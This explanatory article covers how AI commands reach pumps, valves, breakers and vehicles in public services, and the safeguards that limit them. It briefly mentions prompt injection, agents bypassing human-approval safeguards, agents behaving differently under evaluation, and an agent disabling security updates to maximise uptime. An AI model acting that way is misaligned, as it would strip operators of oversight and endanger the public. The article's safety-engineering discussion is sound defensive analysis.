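# Unsafe physical action by AI that commands vehicles, facilities and equipment in public services

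## From an AI command to a physical movement

Unsafe physical action by AI occurs when an AI system's output moves a machine in a way that injures people, damages property or cuts off a service people depend on, or risks doing so. In public services and critical infrastructure, these machines include pumps and valves in waterworks, breakers on power grids, police and fire department drones, and driverless cars that share streets with ambulances. Engineers call the computers and devices that run such physical processes operational technology, to distinguish them from office computing. A command is an output that changes what a machine does, such as a new chlorine dose, a switching order or a steering angle. An actuator is the part that produces the physical effect, such as a valve, pump, motor, breaker or brake.

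Some AI systems that issue commands are statistical models fitted to a few years of plant data to do one narrow job. Others are AI agents, usually language models with access to tools, which carry out longer tasks and choose their own steps. Both kinds send commands to the actuator through a chain of ordinary control equipment, most of it designed long before anyone thought of having AI issue the commands. Chemical dosing in a water plant is a compact example of the whole chain.

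### One dose of chlorine

K-water, South Korea's public water company, runs treatment plants in which AI sets the chemical doses. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes four steps: sensors measure the quantity and quality of the water, a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system collects the readings, a model computes control values from them, and the AI operates the equipment. Human operators also use SCADA to monitor the plant and enter instructions. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, lists the inputs and outputs for each stage of treatment. For chlorine, the inputs are the temperature, the current injection rate and the chlorine remaining in the mixing and sedimentation basins. The model predicts how long the water will stay in the basin and how much chlorine will evaporate, and outputs an injection rate. The system makes a new prediction every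 one to five minutes. According to Shin, an operator working from laboratory tests and reference tables needs more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change in the water. Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System* reports that the Korean city of Daejeon also announced an AI system, in full operation from May 2025, for dosing coagulant, the chemical that clumps dirt together.

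The model's output is a setpoint, the target value that a controller tries to hold. From here on the path is conventional automation, and Seqwater's *Liquid Chemical Storage and Dosing Systems* (2025), an engineering standard of the public water supplier in south-east Queensland, gives the arithmetic. At Seqwater an operator types in the dose that K-water's model would write, but the equipment downstream has the same work to do. Suppose treated water flows at 1,100 litres per second, already carries 1.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and should carry 3.5. The dose is then 2 milligrams per litre. The chlorine comes as a hypochlorite solution with 105 grams in each litre, so the pump must deliver:

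1,100 L/s × 3,600 s/h × 2 mg/L ÷ 105,000 mg/L ≈ 75.4 litres per hour

A local controller, a small rugged computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC), performs this conversion. It turns the 75.4-litre setpoint into a pump speed, reads a flowmeter on the dosing line, and adjusts the pump speed until the measured flow matches the setpoint. Seqwater's *Process Control Standard* (2026) requires control loops to repeat this cycle in under 200 milliseconds unless the utility agrees to something slower. At that pace, a PLC completes at least 300 cycles between one AI prediction and the next. It can therefore enforce a limit far faster than the model can revise a mistake, but it will also keep adjusting the pump to match a mistaken setpoint for that whole interval.

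An analyser further down the pipe measures the chlorine in the treated water and sends its reading back up the chain, but only after the dose has entered the water.

### Where the limits sit

All the limits on this path are meant to keep the equipment within its operating envelope, the set of states and rates of change that engineers know to be safe. Seqwater uses two envelopes instead of one. Its operating envelope covers only normal running, and a wider design envelope adds some margin around it. Ordinary control should keep the plant inside the operating envelope. Automatic shutdowns act in the margin, and beyond the design envelope only mitigation remains, such as a wall around a tank to contain a spill.

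The first limits on the path restrict the value a command can set. Seqwater requires them on the setpoint of any control loop whose variable defines the envelope, and it hard-codes some parameters in the PLC, where the SCADA screens cannot change them. It also caps how far the downstream analyser may correct the dose, at 10 to 20 percent either way, because such analysers are unreliable over long periods of continuous use. With a 20 percent cap and a dose of 2 milligrams per litre, a broken analyser can move the real dose only between 1.6 and 2.4. But the cap is a percentage of the dose the operator enters. If an AI model enters the dose, the cap moves with it, so only an absolute limit would restrain the model.

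The same controller can also limit how fast a setpoint or an actuator moves, so that the machine responds gradually to a jump in the AI's output. Similarly, the control valves on some of Seqwater's dosing lines start closed and open in steps until the flow reaches its target.

An interlock is a device or circuit that prevents a dangerous action while a stated condition holds. A simple example stops a pump from feeding chemical into a pipe where no water is moving, which would send a concentrated dose to the first customer when flow resumes. Illinois General Assembly's *Title 35*, the state's environmental rules, requires automatically operated plants to connect the chemical feeder electrically to the water pump, so that the feeder can run only when the pump does. The State of Connecticut does not accept a connection to the well pump's motor starter as the only safeguard, presumably because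 the starter can have power while no water is moving. It recommends adding a flow switch, wired in series with the dosing pump, that responds to the flow of water. New Hampshire Department of Environmental Services' *Safety Criteria for Chemical Additive(s) Proposal* requires at least two methods of preventing an overfeed wherever a large public system doses continuously. All of these rules apply regardless of why the pump was commanded to run.

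A trip is an automatic shutdown that occurs when a measured value crosses a limit. If the chlorine reading climbs too high at one of Seqwater's plants, a trip can stop the dosing pump and close a valve on the line to keep more chemical from siphoning through. The standby pump does not start automatically; someone has to restart the system. Such trips usually run as logic inside the PLC. At Seqwater they are active only while equipment is under remote control, whereas hardwired interlocks work in every mode. If the hazard is serious enough, engineers give the trip its own sensors, logic and actuators, separate from normal control, and call the result a safety instrumented system. Seqwater names ammonia storage, fluoride dosing and dam gates as candidates for this, but most of its control loops are not rated as safety instrumented systems.

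A trip sends equipment to its safe state, the condition chosen in advance for when something goes wrong. That state may be stopped, closed or, for a drone, landed. In the safe state for a Seqwater water filter, every valve to and from the filter is shut, which the utility's engineers call "boxed up".

The relief device comes last and involves no computer. Many dosing pumps push out a fixed volume with each stroke, so the pressure climbs if a valve downstream is shut. A spring-loaded relief valve opens at a set pressure and lets the liquid out. This protects the pipe and anyone standing near it, but not the people drinking the water, since a tenfold overdose can pass through at normal pressure.

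### The control levels, and where AI works today

Industrial engineers describe the same chain with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels from the machinery on the plant floor up to the office network. The American and Australian government cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, use the model in joint guidance on AI in operational technology to show where AI is or could be used.

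| Level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA and ASD's ACSC list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps | A source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operators' screens | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
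| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past readings, production management | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Language models and AI agents for workflow, and analysis of data exported from the plant |

In this account, operators use predictive models near the machinery and language models for office work. Most of the uses in the table are advisory, but K-water's system turns its predictions directly into dosing rates and valve openings. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit that kind of active control unless a person is involved, and say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology.

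The lower the level at which a command starts, the less equipment it passes through before reaching the actuator. If a model running alongside SCADA computes a dose, the command still has to pass through the PLC, with its value limits and trips, before it reaches a pump. If the model runs inside the PLC, only hardware remains below it. An AI agent on the office network is the furthest from the actuator, as long as it has no credentials for the systems further down.

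### Five ways a command goes wrong

The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a widely used method of hazard analysis, treats safety as a matter of control. It defines an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment, so no command is unsafe in itself. The handbook lists four kinds: the controller fails to give a needed command, gives a harmful one, gives one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops one too soon or continues it too long. For AI in public services, it helps to group these errors slightly differently, by the kind of limit that could catch them, which gives five forms.

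The simplest is a value outside the allowed range. If the model in the chlorine example writes 20 milligrams per litre instead of 2, the same arithmetic gives a pump rate of 754 litres an hour. A fixed limit on the setpoint stops this, and a pump too small to deliver that much might also stop it.

A value can also be within the allowed range but dangerous in the present state of the system. Grid operators routinely open power lines for maintenance and other reasons, so an order to open a particular line is permissible. If the only other line into the district is already out of service, that order cuts the district off from the rest of the grid, which is called islanding, and leaves it with only whatever generation it has of its own. A range check can't prevent this, because a breaker has two positions and both are allowed. The check must also take into account the state of the other line.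 The *STPA Handbook* gives a similar example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, which the crew needs during landing but which could send the aircraft off the end of the runway if they engaged during takeoff.

A change can be unsafe because it happens too fast, even if the starting point and the end point are both safe. Closing a valve on a long water main over several minutes is harmless. Closing it suddenly stops a moving column of water, and the pressure rises by the water's density times the speed of the pressure wave times the change in velocity. For water moving at one metre per second, that is roughly 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 pascals, or ten bar, on top of the pressure already in the pipe. Old pipes can burst at less, and a limit on the rate of change is meant to prevent this.

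A correct action in the wrong place or at the wrong time is harder to catch, because the command itself may look correct. For example, hypochlorite gives off chlorine gas if it is pumped into an acid tank. Seqwater addresses part of this problem at the delivery bay, where the socket for the unloading pump has no power unless the correct tank's fill valve is open and all the others are closed. Timing errors can be just as hard to notice, as when a dose calculated for muddy storm water reaches the pump after that water has passed.

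Finally, harm can come from failing to act or from stopping. If chlorine dosing halts while water keeps flowing, undisinfected water reaches the town, which is why Seqwater protects against underdosing as well as overdosing. A driverless car that halts whenever it is unsure can block an ambulance. This kind of harm is the hardest to design protections against, because nearly all the protections described above work by stopping something.

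### Causes are a separate matter

None of the five forms explains why the AI issued the command. The *STPA Handbook* warns analysts against mixing an unsafe action with its cause. For example, "the autobrake engages during a normal takeoff" properly describes an unsafe action. An analyst who instead writes "the autobrake engages because it wrongly registers a landing" has included one cause and may overlook others.

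The dose of 20 milligrams per litre could have several causes. The chlorine analyser may have failed and be reporting zero, so the model compensates for a shortage that does not exist. The sensors may be working but the water unfamiliar to the model. Shin reports that K-water's models are built on one to three years of operating data, which may well not include a flood of a kind that comes once in twenty years. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a slower version of this problem, called model drift, in which a model loses accuracy as the plant or its water departs from the training data. The developers may have stated the goal badly, with a penalty for too little chlorine and none for too much. An intruder may also have altered the readings, the model or the software around it. If the AI is a language model, an intruder may not need access to any of these, because instructions hidden in a document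 that the model reads can be enough. This technique is called prompt injection.

Two of these four causes involve no malfunction. A model that encounters unfamiliar water or pursues a badly written goal is working as its developers built it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) highlights a branch of safety engineering for such cases, called "safety of the intended functionality". It developed around automated vehicles because older methods were designed mainly to find faults and failures.

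Separating causes from forms helps show which safeguards work against which causes. A fixed ceiling on the dose works equally well against all four causes, except that an intruder who tampers with the model may also be able to alter the ceiling if it is software. A trip that relies on the chlorine analyser works against three of the causes but fails when the analyser is broken, because the false reading that misleads the model also keeps the trip from activating.

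### Why public services are different

A factory can respond to most of these problems by stopping the line. Seqwater likewise designs its control systems so that a serious abnormality shuts down the affected area or, if necessary, the whole plant. This makes the plant safe, but homes, hospitals and fire hydrants keep drawing from storage tanks that are no longer being refilled, so the town has limited time before its water runs out. Power grids can tolerate even less interruption, and an emergency call centre can tolerate none. The usual fallback is therefore to have a person take over. Illinois requires that manual controls can override automatic ones, and the State of Virginia requires chemical feeders that can revert to manual control. Both rules depend on having someone on hand who still knows how to run the plant without the automation. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on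 AI erodes those skills. Operators may also be hard to find, since Shin cites regional depopulation as one reason for building AI plants.

The people at risk also often have not consented to the risk. The National Academies define safety as risk below a tolerable level, and hold that finding this level takes a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. They mention the Wright brothers, who accepted a danger in flying that no airline passenger would accept now. The Wrights chose that danger for themselves, but a household on a water main has not chosen its supplier's dosing software and has no realistic way to decline it. The same is true of a pedestrian under a police drone. This lack of consent is a reason to set the tolerable risk lower than a consenting user might accept, though it does not determine how low.

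The equipment is also old and varied. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that many plants run on machinery that lacks standard data formats, which makes it hard to supply an AI model with good data. Utilities replace equipment piecemeal. When Seqwater replaces one component of a system that falls short of its current standard, the standard does not automatically apply to the rest of the system. This limits costs but leaves controllers and interlocks of different generations side by side, so an AI vendor cannot assume that one plant has the same protections as another.

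Engineers, regulators and AI researchers hold four broad views on which part of the chain should keep AI commands safe. Some think AI should only advise, and a person should give every command that could hurt someone. Others want the limits built into hardware that the AI cannot alter, such as interlocks, relief valves and separate safety instrumented systems, so that a bad command has no dangerous effect. Advocates of runtime assurance want software to check each command during operation and replace any that would take the equipment out of its operating envelope. A fourth group wants a safety case before the AI commands anything. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the AI system itself is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

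## The view that AI should advise and people should command

Supporters of human command distinguish advisory AI from active AI. An advisory model shows a recommended chlorine dose on an operator's screen, and nothing changes until the operator enters it. An active model, such as K-water's, sends the dose directly to the controller. The only difference is that the advisory arrangement includes a person who can refuse, and supporters want that step before every AI command that could seriously hurt someone.

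The main official text is the joint guidance of December 2025, which CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The agencies argue from responsibility as well as reliability. They write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", by which they mean protection from physical harm. On this view, AI is another tool people use to carry out that duty. The guidance is voluntary.

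### What the agencies ask of operators

The agencies call advisory systems "passive". They suggest that operators put a passive system's recommendations through the plant's existing change management process, in which staff review, approve and record any alteration. Their example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The risk they list is that staff replace equipment too early, but a month's notice gives staff plenty of time to inspect the generator first.

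The agencies are more wary of active systems, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They advise limiting active control unless a person is involved, which is softer than a ban. Where AI does update control logic, they want built-in points where a person must step in. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the plant's state could each trigger one. Their firmest warning is against letting language models make safety decisions, because such models can invent plausible but false data. The warning applies only to physical safety, so it covers a model that decides whether a tank can take more chlorine but probably not one that drafts a maintenance schedule.

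Several other recommendations protect the operator's ability to refuse. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system and the system has no standing access to the plant. A model with no path into the plant cannot move a valve, whatever it outputs, and an intruder who takes over the model gains no path either. A plant that lets a model set doses must open some path inwards, which gives up part of this protection.

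Operators should also decide in advance how badly an AI system may perform before the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual work. Contracts with vendors should state when the AI features can be disabled, and the operator should control whether they are on. This matters because vendors now build AI into some industrial devices, so a utility that replaces an old controller may acquire an AI system it did not intend to buy. The agencies also want logs to record the AI under an identity separate from those of staff and ordinary machines, so that investigators can tell whether a person or a model gave a command.

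### Two other ways to draw the line

In the briefing *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, Roxey and colleagues (2025) set limits on AI's role mainly by the type of AI. Tim Roxey is a former chief security officer of NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American power grid. He worked with a group of control system suppliers, including ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric. The International Society of Automation, a professional body for control engineers, helped convene the group, but the briefing is not its official position.

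Their "bright line" is a boundary beyond which generative AI, the kind that includes language models, may not act on its own. A person they call the "command broker" reads the AI's output, looks at the state of the process and decides what to do. Other machine learning needs no broker:

| Criticality of the controlled system | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest: nuclear safety systems, grid systems whose failure could set off cascading outages | Guides the operator, who decides | May act on its own |
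| Middle: moderate consequences | Recommends specific actions to the operator, who decides | May act on its own |
| Lowest | May take limited actions on its own | May act on its own |

The distinction depends on whether a system is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Engineers can test a deterministic system and rely on the results, whereas a generative model may answer the same question differently each time. Roxey and colleagues therefore accept a machine learning system that shuts down a nuclear plant without human approval, but would allow a language model in the same control room only to advise staff. K-water's dosing models would probably be acceptable under this rule, although CISA and ASD's ACSC would urge caution about them.

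The suppliers have a commercial interest in this result, since they already sell machine learning products and this kind of rule would allow those products to act. The briefing also includes a complaint that a lack of regulatory guidance makes companies hesitate to invest. This is a reason to examine the claim about determinism closely, though it doesn't make the rule wrong.

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) describe four modes of human oversight, each suited to different tasks. With a human out of the loop, the AI acts within preset limits without routine human involvement. They assign this mode to tasks such as balancing load on a power grid within milliseconds. With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a supervisor watches and can take over, which they consider suitable for steady operation and predictive maintenance. With a human in the loop, the AI needs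 approval before it can proceed. They reserve this mode for decisions with severe consequences, such as how to restore service after an outage. With a human in command, people set the goals, safety limits and rules for escalation. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend this mode for crises.

An AI's command goes through if a supervisor "on the loop" does nothing, but it is blocked if the person is "in the loop", because they must approve it first.

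Sharma and Pursiainen then assign modes to sectors. For hospitals, they want a human in the loop by default. Space systems may run fully automatically in routine operation because communication delays rule out close control. For water, they want a human on the loop during routine inspection and in the loop for decisions that affect safety or continuity of service. Most of their examples are inspection robots and vehicles, so applying the scheme to chemical dosing takes some extrapolation, and the result is ambiguous. Setting a chlorine dose is part of routine operation, which calls for a human on the loop, but it also affects safety, which calls for a human in the loop.

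### The argument and its premises

The three texts put the boundary in different places but share most of an argument:

1. AI errors are hard to predict, so engineers cannot list them all in advance and block each one.
2. Physical harm is hard to undo, so correcting an error afterwards may be too late.
3. Operators answer for what happens, and they know things about the plant that the model does not.
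4. Therefore a person should approve any AI command that could cause serious harm before it takes effect.

The premise that AI errors are hard to predict is most convincing for AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid reboots. The agencies add that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, in which case good test results would be weaker evidence of how they behave in service. More capable models may make fewer errors without making the remaining ones easier to foresee.

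A narrow dosing model is different because engineers know it will produce a number, and they can cap that number. If every dose under the cap is tolerable, unpredictable errors hardly matter.

Determinism supports Roxey and colleagues' argument less than they need it to. A deterministic model that misjudges flood water will misjudge it the same way every time, and testers will find the error only if they think to try flood water. Much of the variation in language models is also a design choice, since engineers usually build randomness into their outputs, as CISA and ASD's ACSC note. Reducing that randomness would make a model more repeatable but no more correct. Roxey and colleagues also describe machine learning that keeps adjusting as it runs, so the model in use may differ from the one engineers tested.

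The briefing's own history of nuclear controls supports the same conclusion. In the 1990s, American plants ran some safety functions on circuit boards that engineers could test thoroughly. By the early 2010s, plants had replaced them with small computers running well over 20,000 lines of code, and some engineers consider 20,000 lines the upper limit for formal verification. Plant owners offered performance testing instead, and the regulator approved the upgrades. The industry accepted software it could not fully verify and let it act without an operator's approval. A defender of the bright line could reply that engineers can at least read conventional code and trace a fault to a line in it. That seems right, but the argument concerns whether people can inspect a system, and many machine learning models would fail that test too.

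The premise about irreversible harm holds for some commands but not for many others. An overdose of chlorine has already entered the water by the time the downstream analyser registers it, but a storage tank that is slightly too full will drain by evening. The premise therefore supports a narrower rule, like the one ASD's ACSC recommends for AI agents, of classifying each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility and then choosing safeguards to match. Waiting can also do lasting harm. If a storm muddies the river and a recommended increase in coagulant is still waiting for approval, poorly treated water keeps moving towards the town.

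The premise about operators combines two claims, that they are accountable for commands and that they can judge them. The first is easier to defend. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that delegating decisions to AI blurs responsibility among designers, operators, owners and the system itself, and having a named person approve each command does make it clearer who decided. But being responsible for a decision does not make that person able to judge it. CISA and ASD's ACSC concede that language models and deep learning systems are often opaque, and say it is an open question whether tools for explaining them are good enough for operational technology.

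Operators often know the context. One who knows that a district's second power line is down for repair can refuse an order to open the first. But Roxey and colleagues describe an invented case in which the operator lacks the knowledge he needs. Jim manages small power sources and flexible loads on a local grid. Using a machine learning forecast, his AI assistant advises him how much power an electric vehicle charging station may draw, and Jim sets that limit. The forecast is wrong, the station overloads its feeder, and the feeder disconnects from the grid. Jim was in command throughout, but the live readings that would have warned him were in a separate SCADA system. The proposed remedy is to connect the two systems and add software checks. The forecast came from a support vector machine, an older, deterministic kind of machine learning that the bright line allows to act alone.

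### Objections and replies

Jim's case illustrates a common objection, that advice an operator always accepts has the same effect as a command. Such routine acceptance is likely in a water plant. At K-water's pace of one chlorine prediction every one to five minutes, an operator who had to approve each one would face between 288 and 1,440 approvals a day for a single chemical. Hardly anyone would examine them all, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that reliance on AI reduces oversight. Roxey and colleagues mention a speculative story in which grid operators find their AI tools so useful that they eventually let the tools operate the breakers.

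One reply is to ask for fewer approvals. Staff could approve a range of doses for the day, let the model adjust the dose within it, and make a new decision only when the model recommends a dose outside it. They would then give each approval some real attention. But the AI would be acting without case-by-case approval inside the range, where safety depends on how well someone chose the limits. Another reply is to give operators independent grounds for refusing. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training them to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate vibration or temperature sensor or their own senses. This would help with a failing pump, but less with a chlorine dose, which nobody can verify by looking at the water.

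Critics also point out that people are slow, and Shin's figure of more than half an hour for a manual response seems to favour active AI. But much of that time goes on working out the dose, and an operator who receives a recommended dose can skip most of that work. Advisory AI could keep much of the gain in speed if an operator is present, which is hard to arrange in the depopulating regions where K-water sees a need for AI plants.

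Falling back to manual work is a more serious weakness. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report of November 2026, argues that operational resilience should be central to US policy on AI security. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), the coalition cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The figure suggests that many operators could not do without automation for long. It does not show that human approval is impractical, because running a plant by hand is much harder than approving recommendations. CISA and ASD's ACSC partly address the weakness by also allowing a return to traditional automation. A conventional controller can hold a dose that an operator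 typed in, as Seqwater's controllers do every day. This works as long as the utility maintains the older system and employs people who can set it.

Some control loops run too fast for a person to approve each command. Seqwater's controllers normally make several adjustments a second, and grid balancing can be faster still. Most such loops pose no problem for the view, because they contain no AI and people wrote and tested their rules beforehand. The difficulty comes when a loop includes AI. In that case, Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation, provided the design keeps the system safe. Roxey and colleagues accept it for machine learning, and CISA and ASD's ACSC list small models inside local controllers among the uses of AI. None of the three texts requires a person to approve every dangerous command. In fast loops, people command by setting limits in advance, and equipment such as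 a safety instrumented system has to enforce them.

Crises pose another problem for this view. Sharma and Pursiainen give people the most authority in a crisis, because events are then least like an AI system's training data. But they also report that people under stress misjudge more, attend to less and tolerate less complexity. They recommend combining people and AI and investing heavily in simulator training and exercises, which is sensible but expensive for a small utility.

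An AI agent might also find a way around the approval step, which is usually software. ASD's ACSC recommends regular tests of whether agents can bypass safeguards, including human approval. In October 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with the NSA and CISA. It gives voluntary advice on incidents in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operators' controls. It is written mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, and doesn't focus on plant control, but a utility that relies on an approval screen has to consider the same possibility. The design the agencies prefer, in which the plant pushes data outwards, protects better against this because it gives the agent no path into the plant.

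### Whether official texts have moved the line in 2026

The guide to AI agents published in May 2026 is stricter than the December guidance in one respect. ASD's ACSC and their partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They want human approval before any high-impact action, with designers or operators, never the agent, deciding which actions need it. But they also describe "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation gives an agent more independence as evaluations support it and takes some back after failures. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest that several agents could approve a step without a person. The guide concerns office computing and refers readers to the December text for governance in operational technology, so it does not change the limits on AI in plants.

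European law is more permissive than the voluntary guidance. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the EU AI Act of 2024 treats AI safety components in water, gas, heating, electricity and road traffic as high-risk. It does not prohibit fully automated operation, but developers must design such systems so that competent people can oversee them, where relevant with built-in constraints that the AI cannot override.

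In the United States, NIST invited comments until February 2026 on a plan to add AI and machine learning to its security guide for operational technology. NIST announced the draft of the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) in September and did not mention AI in its list of main changes.

A separate NIST project may have more effect. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a planned profile, a set of risk management practices for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. It gives eight examples of AI systems with features that could make them more trustworthy, including robots and vehicles with "deterministic fail-safe controllers" and systems that keep a process stable under verifiable performance guarantees. Only one of the eight, a compliance monitor, includes a human in the loop, and one other alerts human supervisors when conditions turn bad. The note sets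 no rules and invites comment, but if the final profile follows these examples, verified technical limits could do much of what the December guidance assigns to an operator.

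## The view that hardware the AI cannot alter should set the limits

An AI system's commands matter much less if separate equipment makes a dangerous outcome impossible. If a model ordered ten times the right dose of chlorine, an interlock would stop the pump before much of it reached the water. Supporters of this view put their effort into the equipment around the AI and let the AI issue any command within the limits that equipment sets.

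Many modern protections run software on their own processors. This view still counts them as "hardware" if the AI cannot change them and they can work without it.

### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen (2025) state the view most clearly in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, a conference paper from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology. They distinguish between requiring an AI system to be safe and using it safely, and argue that too much attention to the first could deprive operators of the most capable AI without improving safety.

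Their argument starts from the fact that AI is software. Anyone who relies on AI to prevent accidents must show that it meets the same standard as other safety-critical software, and testing alone cannot show this. A statistical rule of thumb is that, to be 95 percent confident that a failure happens less than once in a given number of hours, testers need about three times that many hours without a failure. Showing that an AI gives fewer than one unsafe command in ten million hours would therefore take 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, of running without one. Testers can run many copies at once, but the result holds only if the test conditions match those in service. Engineers therefore have to look inside the model or restrict what it can learn, and Winther and Fredriksen expect either course to rule out much of what makes deep neural networks useful.

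Proponents of this view also observe that safety is seldom the reason for using AI. K-water, for example, uses dosing models because they respond faster than an operator with reference tables. If a separate conventional function prevents accidents, a bad command from the model only triggers that function and interrupts the work. The AI's errors are then a reliability problem, which calls for much less rigorous evidence than a safety problem. The model can even keep learning in service, because the safety argument does not depend on what it learns.

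Winther and Fredriksen illustrate this with a car. Adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings can use AI because a separate collision avoidance function keeps the car safe. That function could use radar or laser ranging with simple rules, and lane keeping could follow a cable buried in the road. They acknowledge that the example is simplified. Lane keeping would require burying cables in roads, and a rule that brakes for any object ahead will also brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

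### A traffic signal, a train and a pressure vessel

In an American traffic signal cabinet, a controller selects which lights to turn on. A separate device, the conflict monitor or malfunction management unit, sits between the controller and the lights. Eberle Design's *MMU2-1600G series Malfunction Management Unit Operations Manual* (2020) describes one built to TS 2, a standard of the US National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA). The monitor measures the voltage at the terminals that feed the lamps and treats a green light as on above 25 volts, so it responds to what the lights are doing regardless of what the controller commanded.

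The monitor has 16 channels, which make 120 possible pairs. A technician solders a wire onto a small card for each pair of channels that may be on together. The monitor treats every pair without a wire as a conflict, so a forgotten wire causes a needless shutdown rather than a collision. When the monitor detects a conflict, a relay drops out and the lights start flashing. The relay needs power to stay in its normal position, so the lights also start flashing if the monitor loses power.

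The monitor tolerates very short conflicts. According to EDI's *NSM-3E NEMA TS 1 Enhanced Signal Monitor Operations Manual* (2017), a model built to NEMA's older standard, TS 1, ignores conflicts shorter than 200 milliseconds, always acts on those longer than 450, and typically acts at 350. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about six metres in 450 milliseconds. A faulty switch that flickers a green on for 100 milliseconds at a time could stay below the threshold indefinitely, so a second check, described in EDI's *NEMA TS-1 Operation Manual*, adds the flickers together.

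In *Green Lights Forever*, Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014) took control of the traffic controller at a working junction, with the cooperation of a Michigan road agency. They could change the lights on command, but the hardware monitor still prevented overly short yellows and conflicting greens. It would also prevent them if an AI system sent the commands by mistake.

Automatic train protection limits a train's speed according to how far the train may go. A computer on the train receives that distance from trackside equipment or by radio, then works out the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time. For steady braking, this speed is the square root of twice the deceleration times the remaining distance. At a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, a train with 1,000 metres left may travel at about 114 kilometres an hour, and one with 250 metres left at about 57. If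 the train goes faster, the computer applies the brakes, whether a driver or an AI system controls the throttle. This protection is software, but it is separate from the driving controls, and the engineers who verify it don't need to know how the driver or AI system makes decisions.

Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, use a pressure vessel to explain the safety instrumented system. One sensor measures the pressure, a programmable safety controller compares it with a limit, and a shutdown valve closes if the pressure is too high. The vessel's ordinary controls use a different sensor, controller and valve. An AI system that runs those controls can raise the pressure only until the safety system closes its valve.

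### Safety integrity levels

No protection works every time, so in practice "impossible" means improbable enough that the risk is tolerable. The international standard IEC 61508 covers the functional safety of electrical and programmable equipment in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to the process industries. Both grade protections by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Engineers estimate how often a hazard would arise without the protection and how much harm it would do, then choose the level that makes the risk tolerable.

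IEC 61508 measures a protection that has to act no more than once a year by its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. For a protection that has to act more often, the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 to 10 |
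| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

To qualify for a level, the protection must have a low failure rate, and engineers must design, review and document it as the standards prescribe. The standards include these rules for engineers because a mistake in the protection's logic would make it fail every time and would not show up in failure statistics for its parts.

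### What one interlock achieves

Suppose a single-channel interlock has one sensor, one logic unit and one relay. It has two undetected dangerous failures per million hours, meaning failures that would keep it from acting and go unnoticed until a test. Technicians test it once a year (every 8,760 hours) and repair whatever they find.

The chance that it fails at some point in a year is 0.000002 × 8,760, or about 0.0175. The failure is about equally likely to come early or late, so on average it lasts for half the year until the test. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore:

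0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.009

This puts the interlock at the weak end of SIL 2. If the AI gives one unsafe command a year, simple multiplication gives one accident about every 114 years with the interlock, compared with one every year without it.

The multiplication breaks down when unsafe commands are frequent. With one a day, it yields more than three accidents a year, although the interlock fails only once in about 57 years. The mistake is that it counts every unsafe command during a single failure as a new accident. In reality the first accident reveals the failure and somebody repairs the interlock, so accidents cannot outnumber the interlock's own failures. If *d* unsafe commands arrive at random each year, the yearly accident rate is approximately:

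0.0175 × [1 − (1 − e^(−d)) ÷ d]

| Unsafe commands | Years between accidents, by multiplication | Years between accidents, with repair after each accident |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 1,140 | 1,180 |
| One a year | 114 | 155 |
| One a month | 9.5 | 62 |
| One a day | 0.3 | 57 |

The last column supports the hardware view, since even an AI that errs every day causes an accident only once in 57 years. But it also shows that an AI cannot be given complete freedom to command, because the same interlock gives only about a twentieth as much protection when the AI errs daily as when it errs once in ten years.

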